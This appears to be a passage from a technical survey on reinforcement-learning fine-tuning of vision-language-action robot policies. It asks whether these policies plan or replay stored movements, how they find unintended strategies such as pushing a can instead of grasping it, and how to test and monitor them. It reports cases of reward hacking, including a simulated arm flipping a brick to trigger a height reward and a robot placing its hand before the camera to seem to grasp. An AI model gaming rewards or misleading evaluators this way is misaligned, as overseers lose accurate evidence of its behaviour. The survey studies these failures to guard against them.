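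The most striking evidence for stored movements comes from *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), which recorded a VLA's internal activations during one task and wrote them into the same network while it faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. If the activations had meant something like "pick up the cup", the arm should have reached for a cup in the new scene. OpenVLA-OFT followed the old path 96.4% of the time, excluding near-ties, but two other models did so only slightly more than half the time.

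The team repeated this with π0.5 on a real arm and moved the original object 10 to 15 centimeters. In all 50 trials with injected activations, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper there, sometimes without grasping anything.

In the simulated tests of π0.5 and on the real arm, Grant and colleagues overwrote layers 16 and 17, which seem to be the last two of the 18 layers that generate its movements. By then the network has nearly finished computing the movement, so overwriting these layers comes close to replaying a recording. The result shows that the late layers tie a movement to a particular place, but not how the network selects that place. In the control runs, where no layers were overwritten, the arm went to the object's new position. So on this robot, π0.5 used the image to aim its movement. This is evidence that the policy adjusts during the task, but not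 that it compares possible futures.

### Policies that ignore the instruction

If a policy pursued outcomes, we might expect the instruction to decide which outcome. Several studies have found that it often doesn't.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained two VLAs by imitation, one with instructions and one without. Across 24 tabletop tasks, the one without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the one with them. This shows that a model can usually infer the task from the scene. It doesn't show that a VLA trained with instructions ignores them, because the model that scored 44.6% was a separate one that never had any.

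Lian and colleagues explain the small gap with a bound from information theory:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is how much information the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the image v is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If a scene with a cabinet always comes with the instruction to open it, the right side is zero, and training can't teach the network to use the instruction. If ten tasks are equally likely in the same scene, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

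LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share the same objects, is close to that second case. The model without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% with instructions. A robot that picked one of the ten tasks at random and always completed it would score 10%.

A more direct test is to remove or change the instruction for a model that did train with one. Grant and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and it succeeded 96% of the time on LIBERO's object tasks but only 12% on LIBERO-Goal. Models differ a lot on this test, since π0.5 fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on the object tasks. Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name another object in the scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell to nearly zero, and the robot usually still went for the original target.

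VLAs don't always ignore language, though. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, measured how the predicted movements of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 changed when they altered the instruction. Using synonyms or naming absent objects had little effect, but leaving the instruction empty or swapping "left" and "right" had a strong effect. They compared predictions with recorded demonstrations and didn't run the robot, so their results show that language influences the predicted movement but not that the models interpret it correctly.

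This evidence against outcome-seeking is weaker than it may seem, because a policy could pursue one fixed outcome regardless of its instruction. The can policy trained on a single task, so training did little to make it use its instruction. The language studies are still relevant because they show that a VLA can score above 90% on a benchmark by linking familiar scenes to familiar movements, which is how a stored push would work.

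### Tests of goal-directed behavior

Psychologists who study animals have had a similar problem for decades. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food, or out of habit. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for food, then paired the food with a drug that causes nausea. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed less, even though it no longer delivered food and so couldn't teach them anything new. Their pressing therefore depended on how they now valued the food. In later work by Adams, rats with much more training looked the same before this treatment but kept pressing after it.

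This test is hard to apply to a frozen robot policy because there is no obvious way to change the value of the outcome without also retraining the movements. One possible way is to change the instruction. Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, and it completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts. That looks like a habit, but a model that handles the word "not" badly would probably do the same. A closer copy of the rat experiment might use only text and pictures to teach the network, for instance, that cans next to this pot burst, and then check whether the robot stops putting them there. We found no test of this kind on a VLA.

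*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. To apply this to the can robot, we have to decide what belongs to the system. If a can tips over easily and engineers run RL again, the search in training will probably find a policy that grasps the can, so the network and its training together count as an agent. The frozen network counts only if it adjusts its behavior during the task, without retraining.

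MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the question into a score. They ask how much better than chance an observer could predict a policy's actions by assuming that it noisily maximizes some utility function U. For a single decision between n options, the score is roughly

$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{U,\beta}(a \mid o) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

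where β sets how reliably the imagined maximizer picks the better option.

Suppose U is 1 when the can ends up beside the pot, pushing is the better method on an open table, and the policy pushes 90% of the time. The best prediction is a 90% chance of pushing, and the score is about 0.37 nats out of a possible 0.69. Now suppose that in half the layouts something blocks the can's path, so that lifting is better by the same margin, and the policy still pushes 90% of the time. Assuming that the policy maximizes U no longer helps the observer predict what it does, so the score drops to zero.

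The layouts matter as much as the formula, because a stored push and a planned one get the same score on open tables. Even a perfect score in varied layouts wouldn't prove that the policy searches for outcomes, since a long enough list of stored reactions could produce the same behavior.

A policy can also adjust skillfully toward the wrong outcome. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a video game where a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. A similar test for the can robot would be to put the pot somewhere unusual and check whether the push ends beside the pot or where the pot normally stands.

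### Plans inside a network

Researchers have to examine a policy's internal computations to find out whether it compares possible futures. Bush and colleagues examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by RL, with no built-in model of the game, and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

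They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence what the agent does. They looked for each of these separately.

To find the plans, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, and their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

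Most of the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from examples. In one, the network first marks a short route that turns out to be impossible, then replaces it with a longer one. In a more systematic test, the plans in the agent's activations became more accurate when the team made it wait five moves before acting.

To test whether the network's activations influence the agent's behavior, the team built levels with a short and a long route and changed the activations to mark the long one. The agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer changed, compared with about 30% after random changes. Similar changes made it push a box along the longer route in 56% to 81% of levels.

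This is good evidence that RL can produce a network that plans. But Sokoban is hard to solve without looking ahead. In the can task, much the same push may work from nearly every starting position, so the policy would gain little from learning anything more elaborate. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Their waiting test also wouldn't work on the can policy, because that policy has no memory to carry a better plan from one image to the next.

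Interpretability research on VLAs hasn't got this far. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found groups of neurons in OpenVLA linked to words such as "fast", "slow" and "up". Turning up the "fast" neurons made the arm move about 28% farther on average than turning up the "slow" ones. But speed is a property of the movement rather than its outcome, and Häon and colleagues didn't look for plans.

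In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), Molinari, Nevali and colleagues used probes to predict how the model's encoding of the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. The probes predicted these changes more accurately from activations inside the network than from the encoding of the current scene alone. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains a world model.

However, a probe could succeed by detecting only the movement the network is about to make. A network that is about to move the arm left must contain information about that movement, and the arm will be further left in the next image. The probes also predicted only the future that followed, whereas comparing futures requires representing at least one that doesn't happen. The paper describes OpenVLA as trained with RL, but it counts imitation as a special case of RL, so the result doesn't show what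 RL fine-tuning adds.

### Blocking the can's path

The can task would allow a fairly simple test. Researchers would freeze the policy after RL, pick starting layouts in which it reliably pushes the can, and lay a bar, say three centimeters high, on the table between the can and the pot. The bar would block a sliding can but not a lifted one. Because the training layouts include clutter, researchers would first have to check that none had an object in the can's path.

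| What the robot does | What this would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the can into the bar and keeps pushing | The push doesn't depend on a free path | Whether the network registered the bar as an obstacle |
| Pushes the can to the bar, then lifts it or steers around | The policy adjusts during the task | Whether it predicted the problem, since the next image shows the stuck can |
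| Lifts the can or steers around from the start | The bar affects the method before any contact | Whether the network compared futures or applied a learned rule such as "object in the way, so lift" |
| Fails in some new way | An unfamiliar scene disrupts the policy | Nearly everything else |

The policy seems most likely to push endlessly. Evaluation has no randomness, so a push that changes nothing leads to almost the same image and then to almost the same push.

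Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The first is to put the bar behind the can, where it changes the image but not the task. If the robot starts lifting the can there too, it is reacting to the bar's appearance. The second is to run the policy from before RL in the same layouts. That policy tries to lift the can anyway and presumably isn't planning, so its success rate would give a baseline for lifting with a bar on the table.

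Researchers can make the can easy to tip either visibly or invisibly, which they can't do with the bar. By the tipping formula given earlier, on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.3, an ordinary can slides when the gripper pushes it 8 centimeters above the table, but a thin can with a radius of 2 centimeters tips over when pushed higher than 6.7 centimeters. If the policy pushes the thin can lower down, or grasps it, it is adjusting to a visible shape. That could again be a learned rule, especially if the training objects included thin ones.

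For the invisible version, researchers would keep the ordinary can and raise the friction to 0.5, which makes a push at 8 centimeters knock it over. The first image doesn't show the change, so even an excellent planner would start with the same push, and a policy that does so hasn't failed the test. The test again measures adjustment during the task, by checking whether the policy changes its method after the can starts to tilt.

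A test that combines changes is harder to pass with learned rules. Suppose a bar blocks the path and the can is also too wide for the gripper. A rule to lift the can when the path is blocked now conflicts with a rule to push it when it is too wide, and only pushing it around the bar works. If a policy did this from the first attempt, in layouts unlike any it had practiced, that would be the best behavioral evidence the can task can offer that the policy compares the outcomes of possible actions.

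Testing whether the policy searches for outcomes would still require examining its internal activations, as in Sokoban. With an ordinary can, researchers could look for activations that represent the can stuck against the bar, in attempts where the robot lifts it from the start and it never gets stuck. If removing those activations made the robot push the can into the bar, the policy would have been using a representation of that outcome to avoid it.

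## When does a new strategy earn the reward but miss the intention?

A person who moves a can next to a pot also keeps the can upright, avoids scraping the table and leaves other objects alone. An engineer who trains a policy by imitation doesn't have to write these requirements down, because the demonstrations already meet them. An outcome reward depends only on what the success check tests, so RL can produce a policy that earns the reward but violates the other requirements.

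*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines success for five tasks on a real robot arm. In one task, the instruction is to erase all marks from a whiteboard using a tissue, but an attempt succeeds if no visible marks remain. A robot that rubbed the marks off with its bare gripper would therefore pass, though the team reports no such case. By contrast, the criterion for scooping snacks into a bowl requires that most of the snacks the robot moves land in the bowl and not beside it.

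Sliding a sealed can across a steel counter saves time, but sliding an open one across a varnished table may spill the contents and scratch the wood. Both pushes earn the same reward if the can ends up in the right place.

### Two cases from 2017

When a policy scores well in a way its designers did not intend, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for stacking, so they added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping. The arm earned the grasping reward when the brick was at least 3 centimeters above the table, which should have required holding it.

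In one version, the program measured this height at the wrong point on the brick, and the arm flipped the brick over. If the point was on the underside, flipping the brick would raise that point by the brick's height. In another version, the arm didn't stack the brick because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Both faults were in rewards for intermediate steps, so adding such rewards is not automatically safer than rewarding only the outcome.

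In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short clips and trained policies on a reward learned from their choices. In a blog post about the work, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The human judges could not see depth in the video, so the researchers added visual depth cues.

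### Learned checks that accept failures

On real robots, no simulator can check the result, so some teams use a vision-language model to classify a video of the attempt as a success or failure.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm on a nut-assembly task with such a model as the only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. They detected this mismatch by comparing the model's outputs with the simulator's success check. Their policies were not VLAs, but Guo and colleagues use a vision-language model from the same family as the reward model to select training data for a VLA.

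Both teams measured how often their models were wrong:

| What the researchers tested | Failures it counted as successes | Successes it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Success check for a can task, original instruction (Gumbsch and colleagues) | 26.1% | 0% |
| Same check, improved instruction | 0% | 31.2% |
| Success check for real-robot tasks, yes-or-no answer (Guo and colleagues) | 8 of 18 | 7 of 22 |
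| World model trained further on demonstrations only (Guo and colleagues) | 11 of 20 | 2 of 30 |
| World model also trained on the policy's own attempts | 1 of 20 | 4 of 30 |

For the can task, the percentages come from clips cut from three demonstrations, and a clip counts as a failure if it ends before the task is complete. The model often predicted success too early, for example while the robot was still picking up the can. Guo and colleagues labeled 40 attempts by hand and found that 8 of the 23 attempts their success check accepted were failures, so about a third of the selected training data would have shown the robot failing. They then accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80%, which they say greatly reduced the number of false successes.

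An average error rate doesn't show how badly RL will exploit a check. If a policy succeeds with probability s, and the check accepts a share t of successes and a share f of failures, the average reward is

$$t s + f(1 - s)$$

If every failure has the same chance f of passing the check, and successes have a higher chance t, the errors make learning noisier, but a policy that always succeeds still earns the most reward. That can change when some kinds of failure pass much more often than others. If the check always accepts a can held in the air, a policy that lifts the can and stops gets the full reward every time, while a policy that tries to put the can down loses reward whenever it drops it. RL will then favor lifting and stopping, and a check that was wrong about 26% of failures in the demonstrations could be wrong about nearly all failures after training.

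To reduce false successes, Gumbsch and colleagues have a second model rewrite the instruction until the check makes fewer mistakes on the demonstrations. They weight missed successes only a hundredth as much as false ones, which helps explain why the improved check misses so many real successes. The improved check still worked well on a real arm putting a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the policy's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with the original instruction, and about the same as with a hand-written success test.

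### Errors in a learned simulator

A policy can also exploit the camera images that a world model predicts. *WoVR* shows an example in which the model predicts a successful grasp but the real robot fails. In its LIBERO experiments, the success rate inside the world model could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO itself lagged behind. *WoVR* found this gap by evaluating the policy in both, but it doesn't report how many of the predicted successes were false.

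One cause is that demonstrations contain few failures, so a world model trained on them learns little about what failure looks like. Guo and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded robot actions in the world model and comparing the predicted outcomes with the real ones. As the table shows, the model trained further only on demonstrations predicted success for more than half of the attempts that had failed on the robot. Adding the policy's own attempts to the training data nearly eliminated these errors.

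*WoVR* uses a similar remedy. Partway through RL, the researchers collect new attempts from the improved policy and retrain the world model on them. They also start some practice attempts near the point where the policy tends to fail, so that the model has less to predict before that point. With both measures, success averaged 82.5% on two groups of LIBERO tasks. It fell to 79.7% without the later starting points, and to 77.5% when all the world model's training attempts came from the original policy. The world model trained on 2,500 attempts with or without retraining, but retraining meant collecting 1,000 of them after RL had begun.

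Policies trained this way also improved on physical robots. Average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on the less precise AgileX Piper. An earlier world-model method without these safeguards reached 18.9% on the Piper.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, instead reduce the reward for unreliable predictions. (This is Zengjue Chen's team, not the one behind RoboTwin 2.0.) People who checked 50 short predicted clips judged 18 of them to be hallucinated, meaning that the prediction was wrong in some important way, though not necessarily a false success. The team trained a network to give each clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and adjusts the reward R to

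$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)R$$

A penalty strength of α = 0.3 worked best on two groups of LIBERO tasks, and α = 1 worked best on a third. If α is too high, training discards useful attempts that have visual flaws.

The method has a weakness when combined with GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group. If only one of eight attempts earns a reward, lowering that reward from 1 to 0.7 doesn't change the attempt's advantage. The penalty helps only when the group also contains a more believable success. On a real G1 robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40, compared with 29 for the team's version of *WoVR*. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

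A physics simulator can have exploitable errors too, such as unrealistic friction or objects that pass through each other, but no published case of a VLA exploiting them has been found.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

When outcome rewards allow unintended strategies, designers can reward the steps along the way, which can also make a hard task learnable. Popov and colleagues' arm learned to stack from the normal starting position only when they rewarded every stage. But when they started practice at random points along successful attempts, it learned from the stacking reward alone, in less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated arms. Imitation gives VLAs a similar head start, which may be why outcome rewards often work for them.

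*WoVR* compared its 0-to-10 progress score with a success-or-failure reward. The progress score sped up early learning but made practice about three times slower, and both rewards ended with similar success rates. Rewards for progress along the way seem more useful for long tasks. In an October 2026 extension of *WoVR*, a real robot's success rate on a four-stage phone-packaging task rose from 30% to 75%. The training combined a separate reward for each stage with practice that started at each stage, so the gain can't be credited to the rewards alone.

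*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures progress by comparing each attempt with the policy's own successes instead of a designer's list of steps. A pretrained video network converts each attempt into a set of numbers, and an algorithm groups similar successes together so that different ways of doing the task stay separate. A success earns a reward of 1, and a failed attempt earns up to 0.8, with more reward the closer it comes to the nearest group of successes. Starting from one demonstration per task, SRPO raised average success on LIBERO from 48.9% to 99.2%, using between 59 and 219 training steps per group of tasks.

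The team also tried judging progress against 50 fixed expert demonstrations per task instead of the policy's own successes. On the tasks tested, training then took nearly 1.4 times as many steps and leveled off at a lower success rate. This is the most direct measurement here of how judging progress by the demonstrators' method affects training. When its own successes were the standard, the policy approached objects along new paths and gripped them in new places.

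SRPO speeds up learning but does not make the success check stricter. If the first successful attempts scrape a can along the table, failed attempts that also scrape it will earn more reward for resembling them. An unwanted shortcut could therefore spread faster than under a plain outcome reward.

### Explicit safety constraints

Constrained RL keeps unwanted events separate from the reward. The designer assigns them a cost, such as 1 for each attempt in which the can scrapes the table, and training solves

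$$\max_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \le d$$

where J is the average reward, C the average cost and d the highest cost the designer will accept. A common method maximizes J − λ(C − d) and raises λ for as long as the cost is above the limit.

Suppose that pushing succeeds 60% of the time but always scrapes the table, while grasping succeeds 28% of the time and never does. With a fixed penalty of 0.2 per scrape, pushing still scores higher (0.40 against 0.28), so the policy still favors it. With a limit of one scrape per ten attempts, the policy can push at most 10% of the time. This prevents most of the scraping, but unless grasping improves, it also lowers the overall success rate from 60% to about 31%.

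Safety constraints can reduce task performance much less when a safe method works about as well as an unsafe one. *SafeVLA* (2025) applied constrained RL to a VLA in simulated household tasks and reported a safety-violation score over 80% lower than an earlier method's, with no loss of task success. However, a constraint covers only events that someone anticipated and the system can detect. For example, a robot without a suitable sensor may not detect a scratch.

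### Human review

People watching the attempts can notice problems that nobody wrote down, as long as the camera shows them. Guo and colleagues needed a success label for each of 500 real attempts, with 50 attempts per task in each of two rounds, across five tasks. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), operators watch a real arm while it trains and can take over with a 3D mouse.

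Reviewing a sample of attempts takes less time than reviewing all of them. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions, and taught it complex new behaviors with about an hour of human time. Sampling catches common shortcuts more reliably than rare ones. If 5% of successful attempts scrape the table, a reviewer who watches 50 random successes has a 92% chance of seeing at least one scrape. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 39%.

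### What rules on method shut out

The strictest option is to reward the demonstrated method itself. In *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, Yuan Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) score each action chunk by how closely it matches the demonstration, without running the robot. They avoid learned reward models and world models, which they consider vulnerable to reward hacking. Their method raised average success by 22% over SFT when a policy learned LIBERO tasks in sequence. But like imitation, it would count a successful push as a mistake.

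A learned success check can impose the same rule by accident. Gumbsch and colleagues use demonstrations to tune the instruction for their check, and if these all show a can being lifted, the tuned instruction might mention lifting. A check that misses 31% of successes at random mainly slows learning, but one that misses every successful push steers the policy back to grasping.

Designers can avoid some of this by checking for the requirement itself rather than the usual way of meeting it. For example, a rule that the can must not tilt by more than 20 degrees allows both a grasp and a careful push, while a rule that the gripper must hold the can forbids even harmless pushes. For the stuck Ethernet plug, a limit on sideways force would protect the connector and still allow a gentle wiggle, which a rule that the plug must go straight in would have forbidden.

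## Can new behavior be predicted before a robot is deployed?

Developers can write a rule against scraping the table only if they have thought that a policy might scrape it. A simple way to predict how the policy will handle the can is to assume it will do something similar to the demonstrations, which all show a grasp. Another is to assume it will do whatever passes the success check most reliably, which may well be a push because pushing has fewer delicate steps.

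### Resemblance or reliability

Predicting that the robot would use the demonstrated method would have been wrong for the pushed can, the nudged blocks and the wiggled plug. But researchers reported these cases because they were surprising, so they don't show how often that prediction is wrong. Li and colleagues trained policies on at least thirteen RoboTwin 2.0 tasks and reported pushing in three. If they would have mentioned new strategies in the others, predicting a grasp was right about three times out of four.

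The success check explains much of that pattern. A robot can't lift a pot or put bottles in a dustbin by sliding them along the table, so pushing would earn no reward in those tasks. Taken literally, though, the second guess predicts better results than the policies achieved. The most reliable way to move the can is presumably a grasp or a push that never fails, yet the can policy ended at 61.2% success. The policy that skipped SFT stayed at zero, even though the same rewards were available to it.

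The prediction may also have failed on one of the thirteen tasks. It seems that a robot could rank blocks by color by pushing them, but Li and colleagues report no pushing on that task. Before RL, the policy already succeeded 70.2% of the time there, compared with 28.1% on the can task, so a new method could improve it less. This explanation is consistent with the result, but it was made after the fact.

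So the check can only help predict which method wins among those that exploration reaches. For each candidate method, a developer would want to know:

- whether the check accepts it
- how often the base policy stumbles into it at the training temperature
- how often it then succeeds

The developer can easily check the first with a short program that pushes, drags or topples the can in the simulator, and see which attempts count as successes. Finding out the other two takes thousands of rollouts of the base policy, and even those can miss a method that training builds up in stages. The forecast would also have to account for grasping improving during training.

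### Nine held-out tasks

Li and colleagues come closest to testing behavior outside the training tasks in the LIBERO experiment mentioned earlier. They trained a policy further on nine of the ten tasks in a set, by SFT or by RL, and tested it on the tenth. They did this for three sets, apparently three times per set with a different task held out each time.

| Held-out tasks | After further SFT | After RL |
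|---|---|---|
| Goal: wine bottle onto a cabinet, cream cheese into a bowl, wine bottle onto a rack | Fell to 0% on all three as soon as training began | Rose by 5 to 15 points |
| Object: cream cheese, salad dressing or milk into a basket | Milk rose from 57.8% to 74.6%; the other two failed | All three rose, salad dressing by 36.5 points and milk by 16.4 |
| Spatial: pick up the bowl between plate and ramekin, next to the ramekin, or on it | First fell by 10 points; the other two failed completely | First rose from 43.3% to 71.8%; the others by 7.1 and 13.3 points |

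Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the training tasks. Two policies could therefore look equally good to a developer who tested only those tasks, with no warning that one of them could no longer do the tenth task at all.

RL did better on eight of the nine held-out tasks, and on the milk task the two gains were almost the same. The main LIBERO experiments used 50 test scenarios per task. If these tests did too, the rise from 43.3% to 71.8% is about three standard errors, but RL's smaller gains of 5 to 7 points could be luck.

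These numbers don't measure how the robot did the task. A policy that lifts the bowl and one that drags it could both score 71.8%. LIBERO's tasks allow few such differences, because a robot can't slide a bottle onto a cabinet or milk into a basket. The experiment is good evidence that RL can preserve and improve a skill on neighboring tasks, but it doesn't show whether a robot that has learned to push sealed cans would also push an open one. Testing that would require a held-out task in which pushing is possible but harmful.

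### What 100 clean tests rule out

Suppose a developer watches 100 test rollouts and sees no push. If the policy pushes with probability p in each independent test, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 2.95\%$$

so, in line with the 3/n limit used earlier, the true rate could still be about 3% at 95% confidence. A robot that does 1,000 tasks a day might then push up to 30 times a day. To get the limit down to one push a day, the developer needs about 3,000 rollouts without a push, and for one a month about 90,000. That many is feasible in simulation but rarely on a real arm.

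The tests also have to differ from each other, since repeating a scenario adds little if the policy always takes its most likely action.

The calculation assumes that deployment resembles the test, which is usually its weakest assumption. For example, a policy might push only when another object stands close to the can, and then only half the time. If 1% of test scenes are crowded like this, there is about a 61% chance that 100 tests will show no push. In a kitchen where 20% of scenes are crowded, the same policy would push in 10% of its tasks, or 100 times a day.

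### Tests in altered and imagined scenes

One approach is to vary the test scenes deliberately, as the LIBERO-Plus benchmark from Fei and colleagues does. The RL-trained RIPT-VLA and the imitation-only OpenVLA-OFT scored within 3 percentage points of each other under all seven kinds of change, so the imitation policy's scores would have closely predicted the RL policy's.

Results in the suite also depend heavily on details of the robot. When a camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time. The can-pushing policy also had no wrist camera, so results from a standard OpenVLA-OFT may not predict its behavior well.

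Real scenes often change in several ways at once. If two changes act independently, their effects multiply. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% in normal scenes, 59.7% with a moved camera and 77.1% with a new object layout, so we would expect it to score 59.7 × 77.1 / 97.1, or about 47%, with both changes. Fei and colleagues define a "compositionality gap" that is negative when the measured score is lower than this estimate, meaning that the combination is harder than it would be if the changes acted independently.

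Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predict a policy's success rate in altered scenes from how closely those scenes resemble its training images. They take photographs of familiar scenes and have an image model edit them, for example by adding a person or changing the lighting. They use the policy's internal features to measure how far each edited image is from the training images, and flag those beyond a threshold. The predicted success rate is the share of images not flagged. They set the threshold so that the predicted rate matches the actual rate for familiar scenes.

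Across twelve altered conditions and more than 500 real trials, the predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. The method also caught a counterintuitive result, in which raising or lowering the table by a few centimeters cut one policy's success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference. However, both policies learned by imitation alone. The method also uses only images from the start of an attempt, before the robot has grasped or pushed anything, so it could forecast whether the robot would succeed but not whether it would grasp or push.

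A video world model can simulate a policy's whole attempt at a task. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's Veo 2 video generator to predict what four robot cameras would see as the arm moves. They ran eight versions of a policy in the simulator and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. They also compared predicted and real success for the best version in four kinds of altered scene. The correlation was 0.86, and unfamiliar objects reduced success the most in both the simulator and the real trials.

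The clips are more useful than the scores for predicting behavior. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. In a third, it touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. The team set up the two dangerous scenes with real props, and the robot did what the clips had shown. This is the best evidence so far that a test can reveal a specific unwanted behavior before it happens on hardware.

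It is less clear whether the video model would have revealed pushcut. These policies also learned from demonstrations, the clips last only eight seconds, and the team lists contact-rich interaction as a weakness. In one clip, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. A video model could easily be wrong about whether a pushed can slides or tips.

### Alarms while the robot works

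During the task, a failure detector might catch what the tests miss. Most detectors give each moment a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A common measure of accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Some failure detectors learn from both successes and failures. *SAFE* (2025) reads a VLA's internal features and reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on simulated tasks it had not trained on. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) splits the features into named parts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and its detector can report which parts triggered the alarm. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.991 for π0.5 in simulation and 0.84 on a physical robot.

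Others need only examples of normal behavior. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the VLA's features are from those of its fine-tuning data and checks whether successive action chunks agree. Its accuracy depended heavily on the policy. On a task with cups, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.93 for a VLA called X-VLA and 0.63 for π0.5.

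A detector that ranks dangerous moments well may still not be usable as an alarm. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) found that such a detector could still give frequent warnings on clean runs. If a robot does 1,000 tasks a day and succeeds in 950, a detector that gives false alarms on 10% of successful runs will produce 95 a day.

### Would a detector flag a successful push?

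Detectors fitted to demonstrations flag harmless things. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) give the examples of stray screws on the work surface and someone walking past in the background in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*. They added a vision-language model that compares the current image with a demonstration and determines whether the difference matters. The complete system caught 85.8% of failure moments, but it still flagged about a quarter of the other moments.

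Unlike screws and passers-by, which are changes in the scene, pushcut is a change in what the robot does. We found no published test of a detector on a successful strategy that RL discovered, so we can only reason from how each detector works.

A distance-based detector would probably raise an alarm, since none of the can demonstrations show the gripper sliding the can along the table. Some detectors tolerate short departures from the demonstrations. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), for example, combines its scores over a time window because policies can often cope with brief unfamiliar situations. But a push takes up much of the task, so using a time window wouldn't prevent the alarm.

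Seligmann and colleagues' other signal, the agreement between action chunks, would probably give no warning during a smooth push. It also needs overlapping chunks, and Li and colleagues' robot has none because it finishes each chunk before it gets a new one.

Ahmed and colleagues' detector might react strongly to a robot that pushes the can instead of grasping it. In one of their recorded failures, the part named "bowl grasped" never switches on. The matching part for the can should also stay off during a push, and a detector fitted to grasping would probably treat that as a sign of failure. The alarm would at least show that the grasp was missing, which would be useful to a developer the first time but a nuisance after many pushes.

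*SAFE* has a better chance of avoiding a false alarm on new behavior, because it learns to recognize failure and does not treat everything unfamiliar as a failure. But its limit on false alarms assumes that new successes resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and a policy that has switched from grasping to pushing breaks that assumption.

Anyone with the can policy from before and after RL could easily test this. They would set up the detector on the earlier policy, run it on the later one, and compare the false-alarm rates for successful grasps and successful pushes. Repeating the test with some successful pushes added to the detector's normal examples would show whether adding them is enough to prevent false alarms on pushes.

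### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

If developers freeze a policy before deployment, customers use the same network the developers tested, and only its surroundings change. The policy also keeps its faults, so if it tips over cans on a new customer's table, it will keep doing so until someone retrains it.

A policy that keeps learning can correct this, but it can also pick up a new strategy between tests. In the invented example where pushing competes with grasping, pushing grew from 2% of attempts to 98% within 24 updates. When pushing makes up 2% of attempts, a test of 100 rollouts has a 13% chance of including no pushes. If one test has two pushes and a later one has seven, the difference could easily be chance. Pushing may already be the robot's main method by the time the change is obvious.

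Learning in rounds is a compromise that lets a developer test each version of a policy before releasing it. Testing is much harder if the network changes every few minutes during practice. In Amin and colleagues' system, the robots run a fixed version while they collect attempts, and the team then retrains from the pretrained model on all the data for that task. One policy trained this way made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

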